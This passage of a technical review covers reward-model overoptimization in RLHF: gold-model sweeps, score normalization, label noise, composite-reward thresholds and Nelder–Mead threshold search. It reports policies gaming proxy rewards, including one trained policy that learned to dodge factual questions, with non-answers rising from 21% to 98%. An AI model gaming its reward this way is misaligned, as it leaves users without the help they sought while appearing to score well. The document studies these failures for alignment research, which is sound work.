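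In Gao and colleagues' runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The gold score would then peak at the same KL divergence but at a higher proxy score, so a threshold measured without the penalty would be too low for training with it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Still, Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training keeps the KL divergence as small as the thresholds allow, so it would be safest to measure those thresholds in runs that also penalize divergence.

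### Putting scores on a common scale

Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so thresholds from different models can't be compared until each model's scores are recentred on the starting policy's average. Suppose the starting policy averages 2.0 on one reward model, whose proxy point is 3.5, and −1.0 on a retrained copy, whose proxy point is 0.5. Both proxy points are 1.5 above the starting average. A developer who reused the threshold of 3.5 for the copy would require a rise of 4.5, three times the correct amount.

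The average has to come from the same policy and the same prompts each time. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry model leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A policy's average score can therefore change when the mix of prompts changes.

Recentring does not correct the scale. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better, however small the margin, which left the proxies miscalibrated. They then rescaled each proxy's scores to match a validation set whose labels did reflect the margin. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead expresses every score in standard deviations, measured on one common set of responses. *Whether or Where?* uses score ranks, which shifting or rescaling the scores cannot change. But ranks are less useful for training thresholds, because once a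 policy's responses all score above the ranked pool, they all have the top rank.

Even on a common scale, equal scores from two reward models can reflect different quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that training on comparisons does not guarantee that a proxy's scores are numerically close to the gold scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from best-of-n sweeps of three reward models up to n = 405. After normalization, the standard Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores, but the responses it selected had the lowest gold scores.

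### Label noise and differences between copies

A gold model that always ranks the higher-scoring response first is more consistent than human annotators, who typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. They repeated the experiment with some of the labels reversed. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

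With clean labels, a fall in gold score under best-of-n was hard to see, even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats). With 25% of the labels reversed, the fall appeared within that range. A sweep with clean labels is therefore likely to put the proxy point too high for a reward model trained on human data.

Under these noisy labels, varying the proxy's size and the amount of training data reproduced the trends Gao and colleagues found. Under PPO, the policy changed more slowly when the proxy was large, so the run for the largest proxy was doubled to 6,000 steps. The step at which quality peaks for one proxy may therefore be far too early to stop training against another.

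Coste and colleagues also trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed. The proxy with the highest validation loss, meaning the worst fit to held-out comparisons, showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. These five copies suggest that validation loss is not a reliable guide, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. This is another reason to sweep the exact reward model that training will use. (Combining the five proxies cautiously, for example by using the lowest of their scores, removed the fall under best-of-n.)

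### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead sought a rule for the height of the peak. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

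The highest gold gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The slow growth is well established, but the exact formula is less certain. Larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a greater variety of prompts.

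Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model, where the responses' qualities are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore extends the useful range of KL divergence by at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the largest useful n grows at most in proportion to the amount of data. The theorem limits how much quality can improve but doesn't predict when it will fall, so it doesn't locate a proxy point.

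Fresh data can also be collected in rounds, with a new proxy trained on each improved policy's responses. If α and β stayed the same and the distances covered in each round added up, Gao and colleagues' formula would make the peak k times as far away and k times as high after k rounds. In the gold-model simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

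### Sweeps with newer models

Some recent sweeps show the same rise and fall in the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubric rewards, which score a response against a list of criteria. On a medical test outside the training distribution, the proxy score climbed to 72%, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600.

In other sweeps, quality levels off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a small KL penalty, and used the average score from two gold models as the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy score, depending on the models, had no matching rise in gold score. Yet the gold score never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak,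 which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

When the gold-score curve plateaus, random variation determines which checkpoint has the highest gold score, so that checkpoint's proxy score is a poor threshold. Wang and colleagues smoothed the curve before locating the peak. A developer could also set the threshold at the proxy score where the plateau begins, since higher proxy scores bring no measurable benefit.

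The plateau also hid serious changes in behaviour. Policies trained against a proxy built on Llama, Meta's family of open models, learned to avoid factual questions, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. The share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered rose from 21% to 98% for one policy and from 10% to 67% for another. The researchers found this only by testing factual questions separately. A sweep finds the proxy point for the prompts it uses, so a sweep of a factuality reward should include many questions with checkable answers.

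*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied proxies that write a verdict on which of two stories is better instead of giving a score. Some proxies wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only the verdict. The policies learned from these verdicts through online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences between pairs. A 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings.

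The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed test set. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, dropping an average of 130 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with the answer-only judges.

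With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, but they measured the peak in KL divergence rather than steps and used different training methods, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The earlier peaks are still a good reason not to reuse a stopping step when changing the policy.

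Such judges don't provide a ready-made threshold either. A policy's proxy score is an Elo rating calculated from one judge's verdicts on a particular set of checkpoints, and another judge's ratings are on a different scale.

### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that results from gold models might not carry over to human judgments, because reward models are substantially correlated. The gold model and the proxy are usually both language models with similar pretraining, and the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. If both overrate confident, well-formatted answers that are wrong, a policy that learns to write such answers will raise both scores. The gold score will then peak later than true quality does, and the threshold will be too high.

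This error could be large. In the best-of-n example above, suppose that errors that the gold model shares with the proxy inflate the gold score by 0.25d². The true gain is then d(1 − 0.5d), which peaks at d = 1, or about n = 6. A developer who stopped at d = 2, where the gold score peaks, would get no true gain.

The most informative test comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*. They ran the same kind of sweep with three sources of preferences, each of which supplied both the reward model's training labels and the final evaluation:

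- crowdworkers;
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from commercial language models, with 25% of the training labels reversed;
- a single GPT-4 prompt with no added noise.

With crowdworkers, the policies' win rate against a reference model rose and then fell as the proxy score increased, which confirms that the pattern is not an artefact of using gold models. The simulated pool reproduced the pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt showed no fall, and relying on it would have led a developer to optimize for much too long.

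GPT-4's labels matched the majority view of human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as another person's did (66%). A model can therefore agree often with people on ordinary pairs and still be a poor substitute for them in a sweep. Dubois and colleagues suspect the important difference is consistency. On their measure, GPT-4's judgments had a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.35 for people. This supports adding noise to gold labels, as Coste and colleagues did.

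But adding noise does not make the gold peak trustworthy. According to the simulated annotators, PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47%. When people judged the best PPO policy trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the starting model's 44%. A PPO policy trained on human labels won 55%. The simulation was much better at ranking training methods, and its ranking nearly matched the human one (a correlation of 0.98).

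Later studies have checked their gold models against other language models. Wang and colleagues used gold models from two families and compared them with judges from two other families. The gold models agreed with each other on 91% of pairs, while their average agreed with the outside judges on 85% to 87%. The gap is modest, but it is in the direction expected if the objection is right.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily when both come from the same family. Proxies gave their own family's responses an undeserved bonus of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. The bonus existed before optimization and barely changed under best-of-n, so recentring would remove most of it. At 4 nats of reinforcement learning, they found no sign that a shared family made the proxy easier to exploit. These results are reassuring about using a policy and a proxy from the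 same family, but they don't show whether the gold model and the proxy share errors.

The objection is harder to dismiss for Raychev and colleagues, whose gold model was an answer-only judge from the same family as the proxies. It may have favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. When they had a different, larger model compare the best outputs, it chose those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, but that sample is too small to tell either way. One of these highly rated policies opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

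None of these studies located the same proxy's peak using both a gold model and human judges, so there is no direct estimate of how far apart the two thresholds would be.

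## Sweeps over two component rewards at once

A sweep of one reward model produces a curve of quality against score, and the proxy point is the score at which quality peaks. With two reward models, quality depends on both scores, so the curve becomes a surface and the proxy point becomes a pair of scores. Moskovitz and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards, found such a pair for a small dialogue model.

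### The task and the two rewards

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a GPT-2 policy on DailyDialog, a dataset of transcribed conversations between people. The policy reads the last few turns of a conversation and writes the next one. The reply in the transcript is the reference. The dataset has about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

The first component is METEOR, a formula from machine translation research that measures how closely a reply matches the reference in its words, synonyms and phrasing. The second is an intent score. A classifier sorts replies into categories such as informing, questioning and directing. A reply scores 1 if its category matches the reference's and 0 otherwise, so the average intent score is the share of replies with a matching category.

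Neither component is a reward model trained on human preferences. METEOR isn't trained at all, so it can't misjudge responses because they differ from its training data, which is the failure Gao and colleagues thought most important. Both components also penalize good replies that differ from the one in the transcript.

### An evaluation score chosen to have a peak

In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged six automatic metrics:

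evaluation score = ½ × [(S + R + B)/3 + (U + V + M)/3]

The lexical half of the score consists of S, R and B, which are SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU and measure word overlap with the reference. The diversity half consists of U and V, which count different three-word sequences in the policy's replies, and M, the length of the longest reply. Each metric is rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values seen in the single-reward runs described below, so an evaluation score of 0.65 has no meaning outside this experiment.

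The lexical half is closely related to METEOR, one of the rewards. AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, the library that supplied the metrics, groups METEOR with BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE. A policy that learns to copy the wording of typical replies will tend to raise both METEOR and the lexical half.

Moskovitz and colleagues state that they looked for an evaluation score for which Goodhart's law would hold with respect to both rewards, and were not trying to model human preferences. They therefore selected for the rise and fall in their curves. The experiment can show whether their procedure finds a peak that exists, but not where a real helpfulness or safety reward stops tracking true quality.

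The sample outputs show how far the evaluation score is from human judgment. In one conversation, a speaker is upset about being rejected by New York University. One policy's reply, "What do you mean? Did something happen to you?", scored 0.62. Another policy's muddled remark about the place not being big enough for a professor scored higher, at 0.66.

### From ten runs to one pair of thresholds

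The procedure has four steps:

1. Train policies with PPO to maximize one component at a time, without a KL penalty. The researchers used five random seeds for each component, making ten runs.
2. At regular checkpoints, record the METEOR score, the intent score and the evaluation score. The default was 20 checkpoints per run, or 200 data points.
3. Fit a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two component scores.
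4. Find the highest point of the surface and use its coordinates as the two constraint thresholds.

In both sets of runs, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the trained component's score increased. In the plots, it fell to around 0.45 for intent but stayed above about 0.55 for METEOR. These curves give a separate proxy point for each component.

The surface uses the same data but treats the evaluation score as a function of both component scores. It is a polynomial of degree 10 with 66 coefficients to estimate, one for each term, such as x²y³, whose exponents add up to at most 10. A polynomial this flexible can rise steeply where there are no data to constrain it, so the researchers masked those regions. They estimated the density of data points across the plane and ignored the surface wherever the density was below 50 per square unit. They call this purely heuristic. The cut-off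 depends on the units of the scores, so anyone using other reward models would have to choose a new one.

The highest remaining point gave thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The researchers read this pair off the plotted grid after checking that a numerical optimizer gave almost the same answer. With a very small language model, each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 GPU, so finding the pair took 80 to 100 GPU-hours.

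### Why the pair differs from the two separate peaks

The best pair was not simply the two separate proxy points put together. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the components. Two different effects could be responsible, and a small invented example separates them. Let x and y be the gains in two component scores over the starting policy, and let the gain in true quality be

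Q = 3x + 3y − x² − y² + cxy

The last term is the interaction. It makes the best level of one score depend on the level of the other. If training on one component leaves the other score at zero, the interaction term vanishes and quality is 3x − x², which peaks at x = 1.5. By symmetry, the separate peak for y is also 1.5. At the joint peak, both derivatives are zero:

3 − 2x + cy = 0 and 3 − 2y + cx = 0, so x = y = 3/(2 − c)

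| Interaction c | Quality gain at the separate peaks (1.5, 1.5) | Joint peak | Quality gain at the joint peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.25 | (1.0, 1.0) | 3.00 |
| 0 | 4.50 | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.50 |
| +1 | 6.75 | (3.0, 3.0) | 9.00 |

The interaction would be negative if both components rewarded longer answers. Some extra length helps, but lengthening answers enough to satisfy both rewards makes them too long. With c = −1, training on one component alone up to a score of 1.5 raises quality by 2.25, and adding the second component at its own separate peak doesn't raise it further. The interaction would be positive if accuracy mattered more in answers that address the question. Both thresholds should then be higher than the separate runs suggest.

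Correlation, by contrast, moves the separate peaks but not the joint peak, because each run changes both scores and the quality curve reflects both changes. Suppose there is no interaction (c = 0), but training on x also raises y by half as much. Quality along this path is 4.5x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 1.8. If training on x instead lowers y by half as much, as a safety reward might lower helpfulness, quality is 1.5x − 1.25x² and peaks at x = 0.6. The joint peak is at (1.5, 1.5) in both cases. Thresholds of (1.8, 1.8) would give a quality gain of 4.32, close to the best possible 4.50, but (0.6, 0.6) would give only 2.88.

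The experiment with METEOR and intent can't separate these effects. That would require changing the correlation between the rewards while keeping everything else the same, and the researchers tested only one pair. Their claim that correlation has a significant effect on proxy points therefore rests on a single comparison, and interaction or error in the fitted surface could also explain the difference.

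### Joint and separate thresholds compared

Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by training policies with equality constraints, which hold each score at its threshold. Some policies used the joint pair as thresholds, and others used the two separate proxy points. The joint pair led to higher evaluation scores. They show this result only as training curves and don't give final scores or the values of the separate proxy points, so the size of the benefit and the distance between the two pairs are uncertain.

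This is still the best evidence that the surface was useful. No run in the first phase had reached the pair (0.23, 0.48), so its predicted quality was an extrapolation from other combinations of scores. Policies trained with equality constraints approximately reached both thresholds and did better there than at the separate points. The fitted surface was accurate enough to rank these two pairs correctly, though many less accurate surfaces would have been too.

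The runs being compared also differ in training method, since only the constrained runs penalized KL divergence. Two policies with the same pair of scores can write quite different replies, but the surface gives them the same predicted quality. Thresholds from unpenalized runs may be too low for penalized ones, but the mismatch was probably small here, since raising both thresholds by 10% made the results worse.

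### How much ten single-reward runs can determine

The data points all lie along paths the policy took while training on one reward, which is a serious limitation. In the invented example, if training on x leaves y at zero and training on y leaves x at zero, then xy is zero at every data point. All three rows of the table would produce identical data, and more checkpoints would not show whether the joint peak was at 1, 1.5 or 3.

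Correlated rewards take the paths off the axes, but this alone does not solve the problem. Suppose the runs follow the straight lines y = x/2 and x = y/2. The expression

(y − x/2)(x − y/2)

is zero everywhere on both lines. Adding any multiple of it to the fitted surface leaves the fit to the data exactly as good, but moves the peak. With c = 0, adding it twice moves the joint peak from (1.5, 1.5) to (2, 2).

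The ambiguity grows with the degree of the polynomial. Data on two straight lines that cross at the starting policy can determine only 21 independent combinations of the 66 coefficients in a degree-10 surface. Real training paths bend, and runs with different seeds drift apart, so the actual data contain more information. But the information about the region between the paths comes from bends and random drift, which the researchers didn't control.

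The chosen pair is also near the edge of the data. Its METEOR threshold is 0.23, and the plotted METEOR scores range from about 0.18 to 0.23. High-degree polynomials are least reliable near the edges of their data, where they have points on only one side. Choosing the highest point of a fitted surface also tends to select a place where the fit is too high. A developer should therefore train a policy to the chosen pair and measure the policy's quality before relying on the prediction.

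Moskovitz and colleagues checked how much the surface depends on the amount of data by refitting it with 10 and then 5 checkpoints per run. The basic shape stayed the same, and the highest point remained in the region where both scores are high. This is weaker support than it seems, because 5 checkpoints per run give only 50 data points for 66 coefficients. Infinitely many degree-10 polynomials then fit equally well, and how the fitting software chooses among them may account for some of the stability. The smaller datasets also came from the same ten runs. Leaving out whole runs would be a better test, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other much more than checkpoints from different runs.

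Training on mixtures of the two rewards would help more than adding checkpoints. In the example, a third run that raised x and y equally would have quality 6x − (2 − c)x² and would peak at the joint peak. If all paths were straight lines from the starting policy, three different directions would be enough to determine a quadratic surface, and eleven to determine a degree-10 surface. To find good fixed weights for ordinary PPO, their baseline, the researchers trained ten policies on different weightings of METEOR and intent. These runs were suitable, but they did not use them for the surface. A developer who is tuning weights anyway can record both scores and the quality at each checkpoint and get much better coverage with little extra work.

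Equal weights don't guarantee that both scores rise equally. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, favours whichever reward varies most. The intent score is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is about 0.5 when half the replies match, which is more than twice the average METEOR score. *MO-GRPO* corrects for this imbalance by rescaling each reward according to its variance. A developer planning mixed runs could do the same, and should check the recorded scores to confirm that the runs went in different directions.

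### More than two components

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of components. The table assumes the same design, with five runs for each component and 20 checkpoints per run.

| Components | Data points | Coefficients, degree 10 | Coefficients, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 300 | 286 | 10 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,001 | 15 |
| 5 | 500 | 3,003 | 21 |

With three components, a degree-10 fit has barely one data point per coefficient, and with four it is infeasible. A quadratic surface is still feasible and includes an interaction term for every pair of components, but it can have only one peak. The degree-10 surface for METEOR and intent had more than one local maximum, and it is unclear whether the smaller ones were real or came from the polynomial's flexibility. A reasonable compromise would be to fit a quadratic only to the checkpoints near the best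 ones seen so far.

Collecting human ratings would add more work. If individual ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, each checkpoint needs 100 ratings for its average to have a standard error of 0.2, so 200 checkpoints would need 20,000 ratings. If the judges rated helpfulness and safety separately, the developer could fit a surface to each, but the two surfaces would usually peak at different pairs of scores. Someone would then have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety before choosing a single best pair.

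Moskovitz and colleagues ran one experiment with three components, adding BLEU as a reward, but they used it to test their search within a single training run and did not fit a surface. BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so they trained that policy directly on part of the score they used to judge it.

### Learned reward models

No published study appears to have fitted a joint quality surface for two or more reward models trained on human preferences, or for three or more components of any kind. The closest later papers either use a single reward model or choose their thresholds another way.

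In a later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a cap on the average score doesn't account for which responses the reward model can judge reliably, and that it keeps the policy unnecessarily close to the starting model. Their reward model agreed with a gold model on about 76% of comparisons when the responses used only tokens that were likely under its training data, but on only 58% when they didn't. Their method discourages responses containing unlikely tokens instead of capping the average score.

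Papers that constrain several learned rewards mostly treat the thresholds as given. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) defines them as minimum performance requirements that the developer specifies in advance. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which uses learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, sets its helpfulness threshold by a rule:

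threshold = starting average + 0.7 × (greedy average − starting average)

The greedy average is the helpfulness score a policy would get by always picking the highest-scoring candidate response. If the starting average were 0.2 and the greedy average 1.2, the threshold would be 0.9. The rule uses only the reward model's scores, so it would give the same threshold whether true quality peaked at 0.5 or kept rising beyond 1.2. The paper notes that the threshold is not externally calibrated.

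*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) checks a component reward against outside judgments. It generated responses with the language model Zephyr-7B, scored them with a learned harmlessness reward and sorted them into six equal score bands between −36 and 0. GPT-4 then judged whether each response was harmless. It judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so the paper proposes −12 as a threshold and aims to maximize helpfulness among responses that meet it. This threshold is a minimum score for acceptable responses. The data contain no turning point, because the share of harmless responses kept rising with the score. The responses also all came from one fixed model, so they can't show what happens when training pushes the score higher.

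A threshold can also apply to each response instead of the policy's average. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared ways of doing this for one learned reward model. Simply capping the score reduced reward hacking, but every response above the cap then counted as equally good, and results were sometimes worse than with the original reward. Choosing the threshold to maximize an estimate of the user's benefit worked better. With a constraint on the average, the reward model can still rank the best responses, but some responses can score far above the threshold as long as others score below it.

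## Searching for the thresholds during a single training run

Fitting a quality surface takes a set of training runs before constrained training can begin. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one run, because it changes the thresholds while the policy trains. The policy trains until it reaches one pair of thresholds, the developer measures its quality, and an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next pair. Training then continues from the same policy.

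### Why the search can't use gradients

PPO can estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the average score, but a developer choosing thresholds needs to know how much quality would change if a threshold moved slightly and the policy then trained to the new value. Calculating this would mean tracing the threshold's effect through every update of the policy and the multipliers, all of which depend on randomly sampled responses. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* when they search for good reward formulas. They learn how good a formula is only after a complete training run, so they treat each run as one trial with one result.

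Noise makes it impractical to estimate the slope by training to two nearby thresholds and comparing the results. If each quality measurement has a standard error of 0.2 points and the thresholds are 0.05 apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of 5.7 points per unit of score. In the previous section's invented example without interaction, the true slope before the peak is never more than 3.

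Gradient-free methods compare trials that are further apart. Moskovitz and colleagues chose Nelder–Mead, a 1965 method that uses only the ranking of the trials. They wanted a local method because it needs fewer policy updates between one pair of thresholds and the next.

### Nelder–Mead with two thresholds

With two thresholds, each pair is a point on a plane, and the method keeps three such points as the corners of a triangle. Call them B (best), G (second best) and W (worst), according to the quality measured at each. One iteration tries to replace W with something better:

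1. **Reflect.** Find the midpoint M between B and G, and try the point on the opposite side of M from W: R = M + 1 × (M − W). If R beats G but not B, it replaces W and the iteration ends.
2. **Expand.** If R beats B, the direction looks promising, so try a point twice as far from M: E = M + 2 × (R − M). If E also beats B, it replaces W. Otherwise R does.
3. **Contract.** If R fails to beat G, try a point halfway between M and W: C = M + 0.5 × (W − M). If C beats W, it replaces W.
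4. **Shrink.** If C fails too, move G and W halfway towards B (the coefficient is again 0.5) and measure quality at both new points.

These rules are for maximizing quality. The paper's pseudocode uses the inequalities for minimizing, so anyone who implements it literally has to give it the negative of the evaluation score. The pseudocode also accepts E whenever E beats B, even if R is better than E. The usual modern version keeps the better of E and R.

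We can illustrate the method with the invented surface from the previous section, where the gain in quality is 3x + 3y − x² − y² and peaks at 4.50 when both scores are 1.5. The search uses only the result of each trial, not this formula. Suppose it starts with corners at (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

| Trial | Thresholds | Quality gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.12 | First triangle: W |
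| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2.00 | First triangle: G |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | 2.32 | First triangle: B |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.20 | Reflection beats B, so expand |
| 5 | (0.8, 1.1) | 3.85 | Expansion replaces (0.2, 0.2) |
| 6 | (0.4, 1.7) | 3.25 | Reflection replaces (0.6, 0.2) |
| 7 | (1.0, 2.0) | 4.00 | Reflection beats B, so expand |
| 8 | (1.4, 2.6) | 3.28 | Expansion fails; trial 7 replaces (0.2, 0.8) |

Trials 4 and 5 make up the first full iteration. The midpoint of B and G is (0.4, 0.5). Reflecting W through it gives (0.6, 0.8), and going twice as far from the midpoint gives (0.8, 1.1).

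If trial 4 had scored 1.80, which is below G, the search would have contracted to (0.3, 0.35). If that point had scored below 1.12, the triangle would have shrunk around (0.2, 0.8), with new corners at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.5), and the iteration would have used four trials.

After eight trials, the best pair found is (1.0, 2.0), with a gain of 4.00 out of a possible 4.50. But the run ends with the policy trained to (1.4, 2.6), where the gain is only 3.28. The developer therefore has to save a checkpoint after every trial and keep the best one.

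### Three practical rules

Moskovitz and colleagues used equality constraints in each trial so that the policy would settle at both thresholds. They used the standard coefficients without tuning them, but found three other details important.

The first triangle has to be near the starting policy's scores. Its corners were random perturbations of the policy's METEOR and intent scores from before training. When the corners were spread over the whole range of scores, the search produced pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

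They also capped each trial at one eighth of the 256,000-step run, which is 32,000 steps or 25 policy updates. Without the cap, the policy often spent most of the run training toward thresholds that were too hard or impossible to reach. If the policy hadn't reached the thresholds by the end of a trial, they measured its quality at the scores it had reached. The search can therefore record a quality for one pair of thresholds that was measured at a different pair of scores. A developer could avoid this by moving the corner to the scores the policy reached, as long as the three corners don't end up in a line.

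Finally, the search reused an earlier result if it proposed a pair whose thresholds were both within 5% of a pair the policy had already reached. This saves training but limits how precisely the search can locate a peak. At a METEOR score of 0.23, a 5% tolerance covers almost a quarter of the range seen in the single-reward runs. The rule also suits learned reward models poorly, because their scores have no fixed zero. It would treat almost every pair as new around a score of 0.1, and might treat them all as the same around a score of 100. Setting the tolerance in standard deviations of the score would avoid this.

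### What one run saves

| | Surface, then constrained training | Nelder–Mead search |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 + 1 | 1 |
| Steps per run | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| Total steps | 1,408,000 | 256,000 |
| GPU time | about 88–110 hours | about 20 hours |

The search used less than a fifth of the training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues report strong final performance, though they show it only in a plot.

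The search saves computation but not necessarily waiting time, because it has to run its trials in sequence. The ten single-reward runs are independent, so a developer with ten GPUs could run them in parallel and finish both them and the constrained run in 16 to 20 hours.

The search also needs fewer quality measurements, which matters most if people provide them. At 100 ratings per measurement, eight trials need 800 ratings, while the surface needs 20,000. However, training has to pause after each trial until the ratings arrive, whereas people can rate all the checkpoints for a surface in one batch.

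### Where the search can fail

If every trial reaches the cap, the run has room for only eight trials. The method starts with a shape that has one more corner than there are thresholds, and each corner takes one trial. Two components therefore need three trials for the first triangle, and five would need six for its higher-dimensional equivalent. Seven components would use all eight trials on the starting shape, so the run would end before the first reflection. Trials that reach their thresholds early leave time for more, but this is least likely when the thresholds are far from the starting policy's scores.

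One of the searches that Moskovitz and colleagues plotted ended at a local maximum of the fitted surface, while others reached its highest point. The searches never used the surface, so the agreement is some evidence that its general shape was right. The local maximum may still not be real, because Nelder–Mead can also stall at points that aren't maxima. Restarting from a different triangle would help tell these cases apart, but would use up much of the computation saved by searching within a single run.

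The feasible region was also small, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge a moderate chance that the first triangle already contained a reasonably good pair. They compare the compute used by ordinary PPO and by constrained training with the fitted thresholds, but they don't include a search that picks eight pairs at random near the starting scores. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much of the good result came from Nelder–Mead.

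Each trial continues from the previous trial's policy, so the measured quality of a pair of thresholds depends on when the search tried it. Suppose a policy learns to refuse borderline questions while the safety threshold is too high. After the search lowers the threshold, the policy may meet it in some other way but still refuse some of those questions. The reward for staying close to the starting model counteracts this, but 25 updates may be too few to undo the habit. Later trials also start from a policy that has had more training, which can make their thresholds look better than they are.

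Cheng and colleagues avoid unfair comparisons of this kind in one version of their method. They divide training into rounds, and all the candidates in a round start from the same checkpoint. The next round starts from the best resulting policy. After the search, they train a fresh policy with the winning rewards, in the order of the rounds. A threshold search could do the same, though it would have to train several candidates for each one it kept.

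Noise can also mislead the search. In the example, trial 7 beat trial 5 by 0.15 points. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.2, the search has a 30% chance of ranking these two in the wrong order. A pair with a lucky result can remain the best corner for the rest of the run, because the 5% rule prevents the search from measuring it again. If eight pairs were equally good, the highest of their eight measurements would be 0.28 points too high on average. The developer should therefore measure the winning policy again with new prompts or new ratings before trusting its score.

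### Bayesian optimization as an alternative

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimization as a replacement for Nelder–Mead. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the trials so far. For any untested pair of thresholds, the model gives a predicted quality μ and an uncertainty σ. A second formula then decides which pair to try next. A common choice, given for example in *AutoAdapt* (2026), is expected improvement:

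EI = (μ − f⁺) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − f⁺)/σ

Here f⁺ is the best quality measured so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose f⁺ is 4.00. One candidate has a predicted quality of 4.10 with an uncertainty of 0.10, and another has 3.80 with an uncertainty of 0.60. Their expected improvements are 0.11 and 0.15, so the method tries the second, which has a lower predicted quality but a better chance of being much higher than 4.00.

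This would address several of Nelder–Mead's weaknesses. The model uses every trial, not just the current three corners, and it can search far from the best pair, so it is less likely to stay at a local maximum. It can also allow for noise. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which uses Bayesian optimization to bring language models' responses closer to human ones, evaluates each setting more than once and passes the uncertainty to the optimizer's model. It also penalizes failed runs instead of dropping them, since otherwise the search might keep returning to settings that fail. Thresholds that the policy can't reach would need a similar penalty.

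Bayesian optimization doesn't remove the dependence on history. If each trial continues from the last policy, the same thresholds can give different results at different times, and the standard model would treat the difference as noise. Bayesian optimization also can't do much with eight trials if there are many thresholds, because the first few trials have to be spread out to give the model its initial data.

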